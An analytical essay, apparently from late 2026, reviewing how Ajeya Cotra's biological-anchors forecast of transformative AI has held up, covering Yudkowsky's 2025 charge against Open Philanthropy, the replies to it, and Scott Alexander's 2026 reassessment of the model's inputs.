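When the superforecasters submitted their figure for 2024, GPT-4 had probably already cost more than that. Their doubling time implies that the largest training run in 2050 would cost about $300 million, an amount Grok 4 exceeded in 2025. Many of them had multiplied current costs by a modest factor. Some argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, or that large companies were cutting back. Cotra had instead asked how much companies could afford and what would give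 them a reason to spend it.

In a comment on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Kokotajlo wrote that he was baffled by how low the superforecasters' numbers were. Their median for 2030 was $100 million, and their 95th percentile was $250 million. Another commenter replied that they had made these forecasts before ChatGPT came out and before much was known about GPT-4. That excuses part of the error, but Cotra had made her forecast two years before theirs.

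The superforecasters forecast algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra, though their question covered only image recognition. With their three inputs, her model gives a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI and about a 35% chance of it by 2070. The superforecasters themselves were more sceptical, putting the chance of growth above 15% in a single year by 2070 at 3.75%, so they evidently doubted much more of her argument than the price of computation.

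Hadshar, writing in a personal capacity, tried to choose the best value for each input. Her guess for the largest run of 2025 was $650 million, closer to the actual figure than either side's, and her version of the model gave transformative AI a 53% chance by 2050. Kokotajlo thought this exercise missed the input that mattered most. He said that changing only the distribution for the required computation in Cotra's model, by lowering it, gave him a median of about 2030. Others later reached roughly the same date through faster growth.

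Epoch AI found that the median respondent to a survey about AI progress in 2025 was close on most tests. Respondents expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, which was almost exactly the result. They underestimated progress on a set of computer-security tasks, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%.

Some forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. In early 2025 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses people at AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75% as more data came in.

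### Timelines at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They meant AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

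The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by then had been less than 4%. They wrote quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, and much of the change depends on METR's single, fairly wide estimate. Their simpler extrapolations from other kinds of data gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

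The new forecasts are about abilities, not economic growth, so a forecaster could give these dates for AGI and still expect transformative AI, as Cotra defined it, considerably later.

Forecasters in general held a wider range of views. Earlier in 2026, Alexander had said that current estimates for the arrival of AGI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He thought that by then later dates came mostly from people who expected the current approach to AI to fail.

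## Yudkowsky's claim of vindication and the answers to it, December 2025

Four years after his critique, Yudkowsky returned to the report to make a charge against the organisation behind it. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) wrote that people kept asking him privately for his opinion of effective altruism, and that he felt guilty about answering when the people he criticised could not reply. On 20 December he posted to both LessWrong and the EA Forum the belief he most wanted to check.

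Yudkowsky believed that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists generally, especially those in Oxford, had badly estimated when AI would arrive and how likely it was to destroy humanity. He thought these estimates had controlled funding, and that their holders had promoted them in public at the expense of "saner beliefs". His main example on timing was Cotra's median of 30 years. As he remembered it, leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected AI later, which fits Karnofsky, whose median in 2021 was about 2060. His example on the danger was Joe Carlsmith's report, which put the risk at about 5%. He also recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that these two reports represented the worldview that would determine whether MIRI got money.

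He asked insiders for evidence against this. He wanted to know whether, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, anyone who expected AI within 30 years, or who put the chance of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial funding, or whether Open Philanthropy had ever put its reputation behind such views. He would not count tolerance of dissent, forum posts by mid-level staff, or public statements that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared such statements to a man in an expensive suit telling passengers on a sinking steamship that it has a 10% chance of taking on enough water to sink as early as next week.

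When an EA Forum user asked about the cutoff under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky replied that ChatGPT had changed which opinions earned people contempt. He suspected that Open Philanthropy had then adopted whatever views drew the least disapproval from the people it cared about, so only its earlier opinions were evidence of how it thought. The cutoff is reasonable, since nearly everyone's timelines shortened afterwards. Excluding the 10% figure is harder to justify, because Karnofsky had given it in 2016 as a reason for making AI risk such a high priority.

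By May 2026 the post had 197 points and 94 comments on LessWrong, according to Yudkowsky's profile there. It had more points than the critique but far fewer than another post he wrote that month, which had 507. The EA Forum copy had 52 points, fewer than two of the answers beneath it, which had 77 and 67.

### "Clearly correct in retrospect"

Yudkowsky made his claim of vindication in the LessWrong comments. Somebody asked whether long timelines before ChatGPT reflected badly on Open Philanthropy, when many senior researchers at OpenAI had also been unsure that their methods would scale. Yudkowsky answered that they did if Open Philanthropy had sponsored and cited Cotra's work, and he blamed Open Philanthropy more than he blamed Cotra. He called his 2021 critique "clearly correct in retrospect" and said it had had "roughly zero impact" on Open Philanthropy. He said he had expected this, so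 he had not tried harder to change an organisation he considered beyond repair.

The critique had little visible effect. Karnofsky answered it within about three weeks but kept his timeline, and Cotra did not list Yudkowsky's objections among her main reasons for revising hers in 2022. One commenter who leaned towards thinking the critique had been right still found the verdict on the funder "weirdly harsh". The commenter argued that many effective altruists in 2020 had expected AI even later than Cotra did, so the report had probably moved them in the right direction, and that it had mentioned that some of her respected advisers expected AI sooner. The commenter also asked whether an organisation could be hopelessly broken if Cotra had shortened her timeline substantially within two years.

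Yudkowsky's claim to have been right is harder to assess, because his critique ended with two separate claims, that the method was uninformative and that the date it gave was too late. Later evidence about the pace of AI mostly supports the second claim.

### What the funder believed, and what it published

A researcher who had worked at CHAI, an AI safety centre that Open Philanthropy funded, accepted much of Yudkowsky's description. In a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the researcher agreed that if one had to ascribe a single view to the organisation in about 2020, it would be a median timeline of roughly 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. The researcher had seen some of this more closely than the public could, but did not remember any effort to promote those numbers. Open Philanthropy had also published a report with a considerably later median than Cotra's,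 and Davidson's 2023 model, with an earlier one.

Davidson's model came out two months after ChatGPT, so a cynic could say that Open Philanthropy had waited until shorter timelines were respectable. A commenter who had done much of the engineering for the model said its basic form and argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. By the commenter's account, Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and testing the results, and had an almost final report well before ChatGPT. The CHAI researcher added that a large, dysfunctional organisation could hardly have noticed the change in opinion, altered its strategy, and reviewed and polished a long report in two months.

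This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was paying for work that pointed to an earlier date before that view became fashionable. It does not quite meet Yudkowsky's test, since outsiders could not read the finished report until January 2023, and the work alone does not show who controlled the grants.

Another commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 whose roughly two speakers worked closely with Open Philanthropy or were treated by it as senior advisers on AI. They took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this secret, because they feared that other people would decide AI was important enough to get involved in without concluding that it was dangerous. If the memory is accurate, it helps both sides, since people close to the funder did expect AI sooner than its best-known report suggested, but the public heard less about their view.

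Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had followed the debate at the time, disputed that the reports were an attempt to use the funder's influence to promote a conclusion. He had seen them as earnest attempts to work out what was true, with the reasoning made public so that others could argue with it. He thought Yudkowsky had overstated how far the funder's beliefs differed from his own, but had the direction right. He considered the researchers' employment by a large funder a minor complication compared with the benefit of having anyone discuss the subject in such detail.

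Yudkowsky agreed that they had been earnest. But he argued that it is very hard to form beliefs about AI timelines without being influenced by what one's funders and friends like to hear, and that Open Philanthropy had not realised how hard it was. He offered no direct evidence that such influence had shaped Cotra's numbers.

Karnofsky, who had overseen the funder's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, also answered on LessWrong. He pointed to his public forecasts from November 2021 and the range of other opinions he had said he could sympathise with:

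| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability, 2021 | Other views he found reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | Up to 40–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 80–90% |

By December 2025 he put the chance above 50% by 2036, and even by about 2031. He accepted that his old forecasts might have been bad, depending on how foreseeable the change had been. In his defence, he said he knew of very few people whose equally specific forecasts now looked better. Many had been confident in later dates, and some of those who expected AI early had been too confident that it would come soon. He thought Yudkowsky's statements had implied an early date but were vague and hard to interpret. He gave credit to Kokotajlo, who had argued with him for shorter timelines and now seemed to him more correct.

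### Whether a late median steered the money

The strongest answer to Yudkowsky was that a funder's median forecast is a poor guide to where it spends. A commenter who described the staff's views in detail, but didn't explain their own connection to Open Philanthropy, wrote that many of the staff had thought they could do more good in worlds where AI came early and was hard to control. The commenter judged that most of the funder's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years and a risk above 10%, and that the staff would have made very different grants if they had planned only for AI more than 30 years away and a risk under 10%.

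Some arithmetic makes the logic clearer. Suppose a funder gives AI a 15% chance of arriving within 16 years, and thinks that a dollar spent on preparing for this does ten times as much good, if AI does come early, as a dollar spent on preparing for a later date does if AI comes late. The expected value of the two kinds of spending is then

0.15 × 10 = 1.5 for an early arrival

0.85 × 1 = 0.85 for a later one

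The funder should spend its next dollar on the early case, even though its median forecast is decades away. If the advantage were fivefold instead of tenfold, the early case would be worth 0.75 and the later case would be worth more. So the defence depends on how much more useful the staff thought early preparation was, and nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

The commenter relied mainly on Karnofsky's 2016 post, which explains why AI risk got priority but not how Open Philanthropy divided the money afterwards. Neither of them went through the grants to show which would have made sense only with short timelines. The commenter also admitted presenting no evidence that staff had treated the risk of ruin the same way.

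Karnofsky gave a similar account. He said he had spent a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 asking what the organisation should do if it had ten, five or three years, and whether it was already doing the most important of those things. He also thought that people often make good decisions with mediocre forecasts. A trader, for example, can decide whether to buy a share and how to limit the risk without working out a full probability distribution for its future price. He thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made the grants worse, because many of them wanted more technical alignment research and less policy work. Others wanted the funder to spend as much as it could on anything plausible, and he did not regret resisting them, even if AGI was only a year away.

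Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought the important comparison was with a world without Open Philanthropy, and he was not sure that fewer people would have taken the danger seriously there. He also argued that when a funder tells researchers that AI is probably far off and will probably not kill everyone, it gets papers that do more harm than good. He attributed this partly to which researchers get grants and partly to researchers knowing what their funder wants to hear.

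The CHAI researcher had seen Open Philanthropy try to prevent this. A staff member once refused to give an opinion on a question because they did not want grantees to adopt the funder's beliefs. The researcher found this frustrating and argued that the CHAI team were opinionated enough to cope with hearing it. The episode shows that some staff recognised the problem, though researchers could still guess a good deal about the funder's beliefs from published reports.

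Another commenter said Open Philanthropy had explained in its write-up of a grant to MIRI that it could have given anything between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and had chosen the lower amount because of the signal it would send. This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that the funder cared about how others saw it. It is much weaker evidence about timelines, because the same commenter had heard that the staff worried that academics regarded MIRI as cranks.

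Yudkowsky also suspected that forecasters had told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. He said that a funder could hire "superforecasters" and be told that AI had a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. A commenter replied that the superforecasters had expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy's own staff, and far cheaper training runs than Cotra had forecast, so if they had been trying to please the funder, they should have predicted faster progress. The commenter also could not find the 1% figure. In the tournament that seemed to be its source, the superforecasters' range implied at least a 5% chance.

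Yudkowsky suggested that Open Philanthropy might have welcomed disagreement only if it pointed to later dates and lower risk. As evidence, he said that all the money in a contest for essays challenging the funder's views had gone to arguments in that direction. The commenter replied that one could as easily tell the opposite story, in which the funder wants others to be more extreme so that it looks moderate. Yudkowsky conceded that he should move somewhat towards the simpler explanation, that the superforecasters had honestly been bad at forecasting AI. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher who had commissioned separate forecasts with Open Philanthropy's money, added that the pace of progress had also surprised some very good forecasters who specialised in AI.

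### The Oxford medians of 2017

The clearest numerical evidence against Yudkowsky came from Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of effective altruism's best-known figures. Under the EA Forum copy of Yudkowsky's post, he replied that Toby Ord was surely a typical "Oxford EA", and that Ord's median AI timeline in 2017 had been about 15 years. Yudkowsky had named MacAskill on LessWrong as an example of the people he meant. MacAskill thought his own timelines from that period had been wrong, but did not want to be treated as representative.

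Ord then gave the results of an exercise he ran in 2017 with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Its director, Nick Bostrom, did not take part. Each person drew a curve showing the probability that AGI would have arrived by each year, without seeing the others' curves. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value is 2034, 17 years after the exercise, and removing any one person does not change it. Ord's own median was 2034, and he thought the results had held up well.

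These numbers are better evidence than most of what people offered, because the participants had written down their beliefs at the time. They refute the claim that researchers in Oxford generally expected AI to be 30 years away. But there were only eight of them, one had already turned out to be wrong, and Ord did not say how he had chosen them. The participants also did not control Open Philanthropy's grants. MacAskill tried to address the funder's views from memory, writing that several of its close advisers had expected AI in 10 to 20 years, and that people around Open Philanthropy generally had shorter timelines than Cotra's report.

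Ord's exercise also doesn't answer the other half of Yudkowsky's charge, because Ord had put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, which was still within the range Yudkowsky objected to.

Yudkowsky's test also concerned what organisations had promoted in public, and Ord's colleagues had kept their curves private. A LessWrong commenter found a document that partly supplied the missing public evidence, a 2017 report on existential risk that the Future of Humanity Institute had helped to produce with Finland's foreign ministry. It cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, 23 years after the report. An Oxford institute was therefore willing to publicise an earlier date than Cotra's, though it was reporting other people's opinions.

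### How far the best available argument should move anyone

The CHAI researcher defended the report as the worst way to forecast timelines "except all those other approaches". The researcher argued that its date was too late mainly because Cotra had left out the help that AI would give to AI research, which Davidson later added. That explanation is probably incomplete, because Cotra had also assumed much slower progress in algorithms than developers were making before AI gave them much help.

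The researcher trusted biology because engineers' inventions seem to fall short of nature's by a broadly similar factor in several fields. Cotra had used such comparisons to set the size of her model. Scott Alexander had accepted a similar argument in *Biological Anchors*, where he said of the report, "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it". The researcher admitted that the argument was "kind of crazy" in an absolute sense and that the support for it was thin, mainly an eight-page document.

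Another commenter asked whether it was a mistake to rely heavily on such an argument merely because nobody had a better one. The CHAI researcher thought not, arguing that someone with almost no idea when AI will arrive may reasonably change their mind a lot after hearing even a rough argument, if it has some connection to reality. The researcher added that such a person still has to decide how to act, and that doing nothing is also a decision.

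The questioner replied that people can produce crazy arguments for any date, so hearing one for 2050 tells us little about whether 2050 is right. In terms of probability, what matters is how much more likely we are to hear the argument if its conclusion is true. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to arrive around 2030 or around 2050. A good argument for 2050 might turn up with probability 60% if 2050 is right and 10% if 2030 is right. After hearing it, they should put the probability of 2050 at

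0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%

If the argument is so loose that it would turn up with probability 50% even when 2030 is right, the answer is

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 55%

The listener has hardly moved, and it makes no difference that this was the best argument anyone had.

The CHAI researcher agreed with this reasoning but denied that the report was crazy in that sense, giving it a "medium" probability of being a generally good framework. The researcher also listed what would make the comparison with nature more convincing. Somebody would have to choose the measurements in advance and explain why brain size should correspond to model size rather than, say, a brain's training to a model's training. They could collect many more pairs of natural and artificial objects and check whether the gap was also similar across fields in 1950 or 2000. They would also need a theory of why the gap should be similar.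 One possibility was that evolution and engineers are both so far from the best possible designs that the gap between them depends mostly on how thoroughly each has searched, whatever they are designing.

Nobody had done this work, and the researcher thought Davidson's model had been a better use of Open Philanthropy's time. That may be right, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's original objection. Both sides agreed that the connection between biology and AI was poorly supported, but disagreed about whether the support was enough to act on. The researcher thought Open Philanthropy had faced a similar choice between 2016 and 2020, and had made a great decision in putting a lot of effort into the possibility of AGI within two decades on the basis of weak arguments.

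Kokotajlo confirmed that he saw his forecasts as building on Cotra's, and said he had reached his median of about 2030 by changing the numbers in her spreadsheet. A commenter asked why, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, he did not admit that the intuition came first and the numbers afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions. He accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said that intuition played a central role in his forecasts.

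### Yudkowsky's own record

Several people thought it unfair to judge Cotra's explicit forecast without asking what Yudkowsky had predicted. He had never published a full timeline, so they had to work from scattered remarks:

| Year | What Yudkowsky said or did | What it seems to imply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Bet Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030 | Median of about 2030 | Open |
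| 2021 | Wrote in the critique that his behaviour suggested a median well before 2050 | No particular year | Open |
| 2022 | Gave AI a 16% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, against Christiano's 8% | Faster progress than Christiano expected | AI reached gold level in 2025 |
| December 2022 | Guessed that scaling ChatGPT would not produce AGI, and that a child conceived then might have a "fair chance" of living to see kindergarten | Median of about 2028, on one reading | Open |

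A LessWrong commenter took the bet and the kindergarten remark to imply that Yudkowsky's median date for an AI that could kill everyone and run the economy by itself was 2028 to 2030. Both were partly jokes, but the commenter counted them to avoid rewarding people for joking instead of writing 100-page reports. The commenter guessed that in 2020 Cotra's median for the same event would have been about 2056. By the commenter's estimates, Yudkowsky's forecast would look better than Cotra's if such an AI arrived before 2037. The commenter put the chance of that at about 55%, so Yudkowsky was only slightly ahead.

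The commenter did not explain the choice of 2037. It is close to 2038, the arrival year that would make 2029 and 2056 wrong by the same factor. Those dates are 9 and 36 years after Cotra's report, and 2038 is 18 years after it, which is twice 9 and half of 36. If the errors are measured in years instead, the dividing line is 2042 or 2043, which is more favourable to Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky made his remark about ChatGPT to dampen the latest excitement, and also guessed that AGI would take "surprisingly long" from there. A "fair chance" of a child's survival need not mean 50%. Because developers have added new training methods to ChatGPT's successors, such as those behind reasoning models, AGI's arrival would not necessarily prove him wrong about scaling alone.

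Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He wrote that people can do better by saying "I don't know" than by saying many wrong things, and summed up his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He had called her date too late only because he thought a critic who finds a predictable error should give its direction. One reader thought he should not have given even a direction.

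The commenter answered that Yudkowsky's behaviour implied more than ignorance. He had repeatedly treated people who expected AGI around 2050 as fools, which would be very unfair if it came after 2037, but had rarely objected to people who expected it within a few years. Several prominent forecasts named 2027, and if those turned out much too early, Cotra would deserve credit for pushing the other way. Yudkowsky said he had disliked the title *AI 2027* but had not complained because he expected complaining to do no good. Kokotajlo replied that his group had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had asked them to. Yudkowsky noted that not asking may have been an error. This is a small reason to doubt his judgement of when criticism is useless, including his decision not to press Open Philanthropy further.

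An older EA Forum post, *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argues more broadly that Yudkowsky made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career, and does not seem to have learned from the failures. Its author later said that a second version would either drop the conclusion about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. Some of the examples date from Yudkowsky's youth, including a prediction from about 2000, which he called "only a guess", that his team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020. His forecasts from two decades earlier are weak evidence about the merits of his criticism of Cotra.

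The Olympiad forecast is the only clear result in the table, and it favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by a factor of two. This is a modest advantage on one question, and Christiano advised Cotra but did not write her forecast. Yudkowsky refused to give numbers, which protected him from being badly wrong but also means he can claim less credit than someone who had published a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

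### Whether anyone can call the forecast wrong yet

The pseudonymous EA Forum user titotal objected that nobody could know whether the timelines were bad, because AGI had not arrived. Matthew Barnett, who had criticised Cotra's hardware forecast in 2022, pointed out that Cotra's median was for transformative AI, which would raise economic growth tenfold. Cotra had noted that most economists considered even 6% growth a year implausible this century. Barnett therefore thought that a median of about 2050 was still reasonable and that nothing had falsified the report's timelines. His own median for the same event was about 2045.

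He was right that the report forecast transformative AI. Yudkowsky had described its 30-year median as a forecast of AGI, which could arrive years before growth accelerated. Even transformative AI in 2035 would not strictly refute Cotra, who had given it about a 15% chance by 2036. It would favour someone who had given 50% over her by a factor of 0.50 ÷ 0.15, or a little over three. If 2036 passed without it, the evidence would favour her by a factor of 0.85 ÷ 0.50, or 1.7.

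But a forecast can become implausible long before its date arrives. In 2022 Cotra had moved her median to about 2040, and Karnofsky's had moved from 2060 to about 2031, so Barnett was defending the date after the people responsible for it had abandoned it. His defence also depends on economic growth being the event that matters. Yudkowsky's complaint was about preparing for an AI that could kill everyone, and such an AI might exist while the world economy was still growing at 3% a year.

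## Alexander's 2026 reassessment and the dispute over why the date was late

Scott Alexander published *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on 12 February 2026, less than two months after Yudkowsky called his own critique correct in retrospect. Alexander thought that most of Cotra's disputed assumptions had held up but that her date was about twenty years too late, and he wanted to know why.

### One bad input

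In Alexander's view, three of Cotra's assumptions looked strange in 2020 but proved correct. She assumed that AI would improve mainly because developers used more computation, that forecasters could treat better techniques as a multiplier on that computation, and that the distance to AGI was roughly what the anchors implied. He blamed the late date on the rate of algorithmic progress, which he put at 200% a year against a forecast of 30%, and on a few smaller errors that also happened to push the date later.

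Alexander found this sobering, because one bad number can spoil a forecast that is otherwise nearly right. He also found it encouraging, because correcting that number gives a date that still looks sensible six years later. He took the episode as evidence against dismissing all such forecasts.

Epoch AI's measurements support the first two of the three bets. For the third, Alexander offers only his impression that the anchors fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it feels like it still has to go. That bet concerns the use of biology to set the compute requirement, which Yudkowsky attacked and Kokotajlo's group dropped. In the group's original model, Lifland and colleagues kept effective compute but worked out how much of it AI needed from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

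### Whether the anchors cancelled out

Alexander defended the anchors mainly by arguing that their errors cancelled. He thought the most plausible case was a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, which lies near the middle of Cotra's range. Removing the other anchors barely changes the model's estimates. He added that the gaps between the horizon anchors hardly matter when effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude.

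Whether they matter depends on how fast effective compute grows. The table compares the dates under Cotra's assumptions with the dates if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from about 10^29 FLOP in 2025, with no limit on the gain from algorithms.

| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Date under Cotra's assumptions | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2036 | 2027 |
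| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2043 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2044 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2063 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2078 | 2037 |

Under Cotra's assumptions, the long-horizon date comes 27 years after the short-horizon one, so the choice between them mattered a great deal in 2020. At the measured growth rate, the gap is seven years.

The dates in the last column also make the anchors hard to test. If AGI arrives in 2027, it will fit the short-horizon anchor, which Alexander says the evidence has ruled out. Arrival in 2030 would fit the medium-horizon anchor, and arrival in 2034 the long-horizon one. Almost any date in the next decade will match some biological quantity, so a match will be weak evidence that biology was useful for forecasting AGI. Alexander left open whether the averaging had worked as intended or Cotra had been lucky.

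*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, posted on LessWrong three days later, rejected cancellation as a defence. It gave the example of a government economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, but with a 10% chance that output falls to nothing because Christ returns and ends all toil, and a 10% chance that it grows 100,000-fold because aliens share their technology. The extremes may cancel, but a prime minister who saw them would distrust the rest of the forecast too. The reply argued that the evolution anchor deserved the same distrust, since more than 90% of the computation it counts took place in nematodes, which seem to have no bearing on how humans evolved.

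The author admits the comparison is exaggerated. Cotra used the evolution anchor partly as a cautious upper limit, and counting every animal is a reasonable way to set one. But the fact that two extreme anchors cancel out isn't evidence that the middle one is right.

Alexander doubted that any of Cotra's horizons was quite right. The AI Futures Project had guessed that AI would need to handle tasks lasting a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously improve itself, and he placed this between her anchors of hours and years. But her long-horizon anchor begins at 12 days, so it covers that guess, if the two kinds of horizon are comparable at all. Alexander thought horizons of years were unnecessary because people hand long projects on to others. He argued that if the average employee leaves an AI laboratory within a year, employees who each stay briefly must be able to complete long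 projects. A reader on Astral Codex Ten replied that a company where a tenth of the staff stay for years is very different from one where everybody leaves.

### From a corrected input to a working method

Alexander relied on a recalculation by John Croxton that gave a date of about 2030. The measured growth rates alone gave late 2034, so Croxton also had to lower the computation requirement to reach the earlier date. Croxton made the recalculation when forecasters already knew which input had failed. In a model with this many inputs, someone who changes one or two with hindsight can often reach a believable date.

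Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. But in her model, correcting only the rate would not have been enough, because her thousandfold limit on the total gain would still have held the medium-horizon date at 2044.

AGI had not arrived, so Alexander compared the corrected date with current opinion, which soon changed. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. If AGI comes that early, the corrected model will also have been late, though by far less than the original. One reader of Astral Codex Ten asked why Alexander had listed Davidson's forecast of 2043 as a failure but Epoch AI's forecast of full automation in the 2040s as undecided. Alexander replied that Davidson had relied on a rate now known to be wrong, while Epoch AI still stood by its forecast,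 but he agreed that this was a judgement call.

Another reader wondered whether the threefold rate would last. If algorithms improve quickly only where easy gains remain, progress at the frontier should slow too. Alexander did not know. He thought the easy gains would run out if building AGI is one fixed problem, but perhaps not if each level of ability is a new problem.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* offers a more general account of when a chain of rough guesses works. The author tried to estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States from guesses about how often people buy cars, how long a sale takes and how many salespeople a dealership employs. The guesses give 6,000, and the true figure is about 60,000. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, some of the errors cancel, and the typical error in the answer is

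2^√5 ≈ 4.7

That is good for an estimate made at a desk, but the method needs every guess to be roughly right, and one baseless guess ruins the answer.

Guessing a growth rate is especially risky because the error compounds. Over twelve years, algorithms that improve by 30% a year gain a factor of 1.3^12 ≈ 23, while algorithms that improve threefold a year gain a factor of 3^12 ≈ 530,000. A 2.3-fold difference in the yearly factor thus becomes a roughly 23,000-fold difference in the total.

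David Schneider-Joseph, who had advised Croxton, found a problem that correcting the growth rates would not fix. Cotra estimated how far the methods of 2020 lagged behind the brain partly by comparing natural organs with machines. Someone making these comparisons in 2000 or 2040 would have reached nearly the same answer, although even at Cotra's slow rates the computation requirement falls by a factor of 50 to 1,000 in twenty years. A forecaster therefore cannot use the comparisons to determine which year's methods the estimate describes.

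Alexander answered that Cotra had also judged AI systems against animals with similar numbers of neurons, a comparison that does change as AI improves. He still thought the objection new and interesting enough to repeat in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, where he asked people who knew the report better whether everybody had missed it.

### Whether a sensitivity analysis would have caught the error

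A sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when each input varies over its plausible range. Alexander thought Cotra had done this in spirit, because she said which inputs mattered most and gave readers tools for changing them. But her model gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the median forecast of 2026. He agreed with Marius Hobbhahn that she should have entered the rates as distributions rather than single numbers. A formal analysis might then have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial and given more probability to very early dates.

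It would have worked only if Cotra had varied the right assumptions. For the medium-horizon anchor, an analyst who kept the thousandfold limit and varied only the rate would have concluded that slower progress was the only risk.

Cotra's main source supported a much wider range of halving times than the 24 to 42 months she assumed. Schneider-Joseph pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that Hernandez and Brown had reported a halving time of 16 months on ImageNet, but also halving times from 25 days to six months on other tasks, mostly harder ones that researchers had tackled with transformers. If Cotra had given real weight to those tasks and also relaxed the limit, her distribution would have put a good deal more probability on earlier years.

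A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* would not have published a date. In 2015 the commenter had to forecast the 2025 market for carbon-fibre parts in cars, and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. They persuaded the company to explain this in its report and to offer a chart of possible paths instead of a single forecast. Alexander preferred to keep the estimate but give it little weight, as a small piece of evidence where people have almost none. He warned that many critics of the biological-anchors report had treated its uncertainty as a reason to stop worrying, even though an uncertain forecast could be too late as easily as too early.

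### What counts as a new paradigm

Alexander thought Yudkowsky was partly right. Yudkowsky had expected a change in AI too large for Cotra to represent as algorithmic progress, but Alexander saw none by early 2026, and progress had stayed fairly smooth and measurable. Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better. Deep learning did seem to be succeeding quickly, so Alexander thought the argument for an earlier date was basically right.

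Alexander also thought nostalgebraist was only partly right. In his view, nostalgebraist was wrong to treat Moore's Law as the weak point but "spiritually correct" that a complicated model could depend on one or two loose guesses. Nostalgebraist had mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing, and it turned out to be the guess that mattered. One reader thought Alexander was too charitable to a critic whose main objection had failed.

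Yudkowsky disputed the verdict in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, citing reasoning models. Developers train these models through reinforcement learning, having a language model work through problems at length and rewarding it for correct answers. The trained model then writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so it uses more computation per question. Yudkowsky wrote that this was exactly the kind of thing he had meant when he said other algorithms would consume computing power differently.

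Yudkowsky recalled telling Paul Christiano in the 2010s that developers would use reinforcement learning on successful reasoning, while Christiano hoped they would train AI only to imitate people. Yudkowsky said he left this out of the critique because there were many other possibilities and he did not want to draw attention to it. The public evidence for his foresight is weaker. Another commenter quoted a line about "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way", which fits reasoning models but would also fit many other inventions.

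Alexander edited the passage and explained his reading. Yudkowsky had said that improved mixture-of-experts techniques would still belong to deep learning, so Alexander had assumed that a new paradigm must be something bigger. Reasoning models had seemed to him to belong to deep learning too. Yudkowsky blamed his own writing for the confusion. He had meant that a change of that size was enough to invalidate the calculation, because Cotra's assumptions covered a much narrower set of methods than deep learning.

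No new paradigm has replaced deep learning, so Yudkowsky's claim remains unconfirmed if it requires one. If it requires only techniques that cut the computation needed faster than Cotra assumed, steady improvements in ordinary training probably confirmed it before reasoning models existed. On that reading, however, he is making the same point as Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn, who argued within her framework that she had set the rate too low. His more distinctive claim was that developers would use computation in a way she had not counted. Reasoning models support this, since Cotra's model includes the computation used to train a system but not the computation used to run it afterwards.

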